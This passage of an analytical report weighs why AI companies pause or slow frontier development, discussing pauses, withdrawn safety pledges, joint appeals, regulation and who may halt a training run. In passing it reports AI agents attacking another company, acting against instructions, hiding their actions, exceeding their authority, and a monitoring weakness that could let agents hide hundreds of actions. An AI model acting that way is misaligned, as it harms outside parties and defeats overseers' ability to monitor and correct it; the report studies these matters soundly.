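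The timing is also evidence against fear as the cause of OpenAI's pause. If Altman believed what he wrote in 2015, he had feared for everyone's life, including his own, for eleven years, but OpenAI paused only after its agents attacked another company. The same reasoning applied to the H5N1 researchers' pause, but it is weaker here because the attack also gave OpenAI new evidence that its models could act against instructions and hide what they were doing. The executives may therefore have come to believe more strongly in the danger at the same time as the attack harmed their reputation.

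Ordinary commercial caution probably explains most of OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that exceeds its authority is dangerous, but banks and hospitals also can't use it, so a company that had never thought about extinction would have had the same reason to drop it.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence for the optimists. Amodei stressed that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. He worried that AI would soon improve itself faster than people could understand or control it, which is close to the danger that would kill the developers too. He did not say he was afraid for his own life, but few executives would say that in public. Either fear for everyone or a founder's sense of responsibility would have led to the same delay.

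Critics see commercial motives as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slower pace. A company in the lead has an interest in its rivals slowing down. The Chinese version of the UA.News article cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who argues that slowing down suits the companies financially because each more capable model costs far more than the last, and investors can more easily see a route to profit if spending slows.

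Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after it went public. A broker also recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. It does suggest that they did not expect the six-week delay to cost the company much.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards self-improving superintelligence. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. His belief in the danger seems to have outweighed the money, as the optimists would predict, but his resignation did not stop any training.

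### A withdrawn pledge and continued growth

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for itself as its models improve, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

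The new policy makes the effect condition a company rule, because pausing removes much of the danger only when no rival is close behind. The old pledge applied regardless of what rivals did. The November delay is consistent with the new policy, since Karpf and others thought Anthropic was ahead. But its lead was not secure. Less than two weeks before the delay, OpenAI had claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work.

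Developers kept releasing models and raising money around the time of the pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early in September and its Sol and Luna models later that month. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest share sale in history, and OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic's six-week delay is 6 to 12 percent of that time, and it affects only one company.

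Some of the restraint may outlast the pauses. Permanently using a fifth more computing power for monitoring, or training models on isolated machines, restrains a company for as long as it keeps those rules. Rohin Shah's early argument required only that developers notice failures and fix them, and OpenAI did this after both incidents, though it is less clear whether it fixed the causes. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

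### Appeals to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter stating that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). The request is cautious, since the signatories ask for the ability to slow down later and do not ask anyone to stop now.

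The signatories worked for companies that could have slowed down on their own, but developers say this would not help. According to a summary published by Fudan University of a report, apparently Anthropic's own from June 2026, a company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. A worthwhile pause would require well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way to check that they had. This argument resembles the race models, in which quitting removes only a small part of the danger.

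By August the companies seemed to be slowing together anyway. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and in November he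 called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The other companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, withholding capabilities would protect outsiders from misuse but do little about a system that escapes during testing.

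Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". But later that month the two countries agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agreed to slow down together, a court might treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei concluded in November that only legislation could make every company comply. He proposed that American law require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and limit both self-improvement and the pace of the most advanced models. Companies would at first have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later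 ones, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders could not easily compare their figures. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence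 than build it in a way that gave up human control.

These appeals may be both sincere and convenient, since offering to show restraint only if others do lets each company keep going while the others hesitate. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas politicians and a wary public are arguing about AI openly. The offer of embedded evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because evaluators could expose a company that broke its word. They would also help rivals trust each other, and in the race models that trust keeps restraint from collapsing.

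OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a company can pause alone for a few weeks, but not that any company would do so for a year. The February policy change suggests that Anthropic would not pause that long if a rival were close behind.

### Who can halt a training run

OpenAI staff can pause a training run before any executive hears about it. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the more capable models use tools.

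This gives the people who know most about a run some power to stop it, which Thiokol's engineers did not have the night before Challenger's launch. But they are supposed to stop only a particular activity for a particular reason, after the system detects a problem. Cancelling a model or postponing the next one is a decision for the company's leaders, who have obligations to investors as well as fears of their own.

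Outsiders have less power. Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would verify, report and advise, but he did not propose letting them order a company to stop. His November proposals would let a regulator forbid the release of a model it considered too dangerous, if Congress agreed. An employee who thinks the whole project should end can argue inside the company, sign a letter or resign, as Coxon did.
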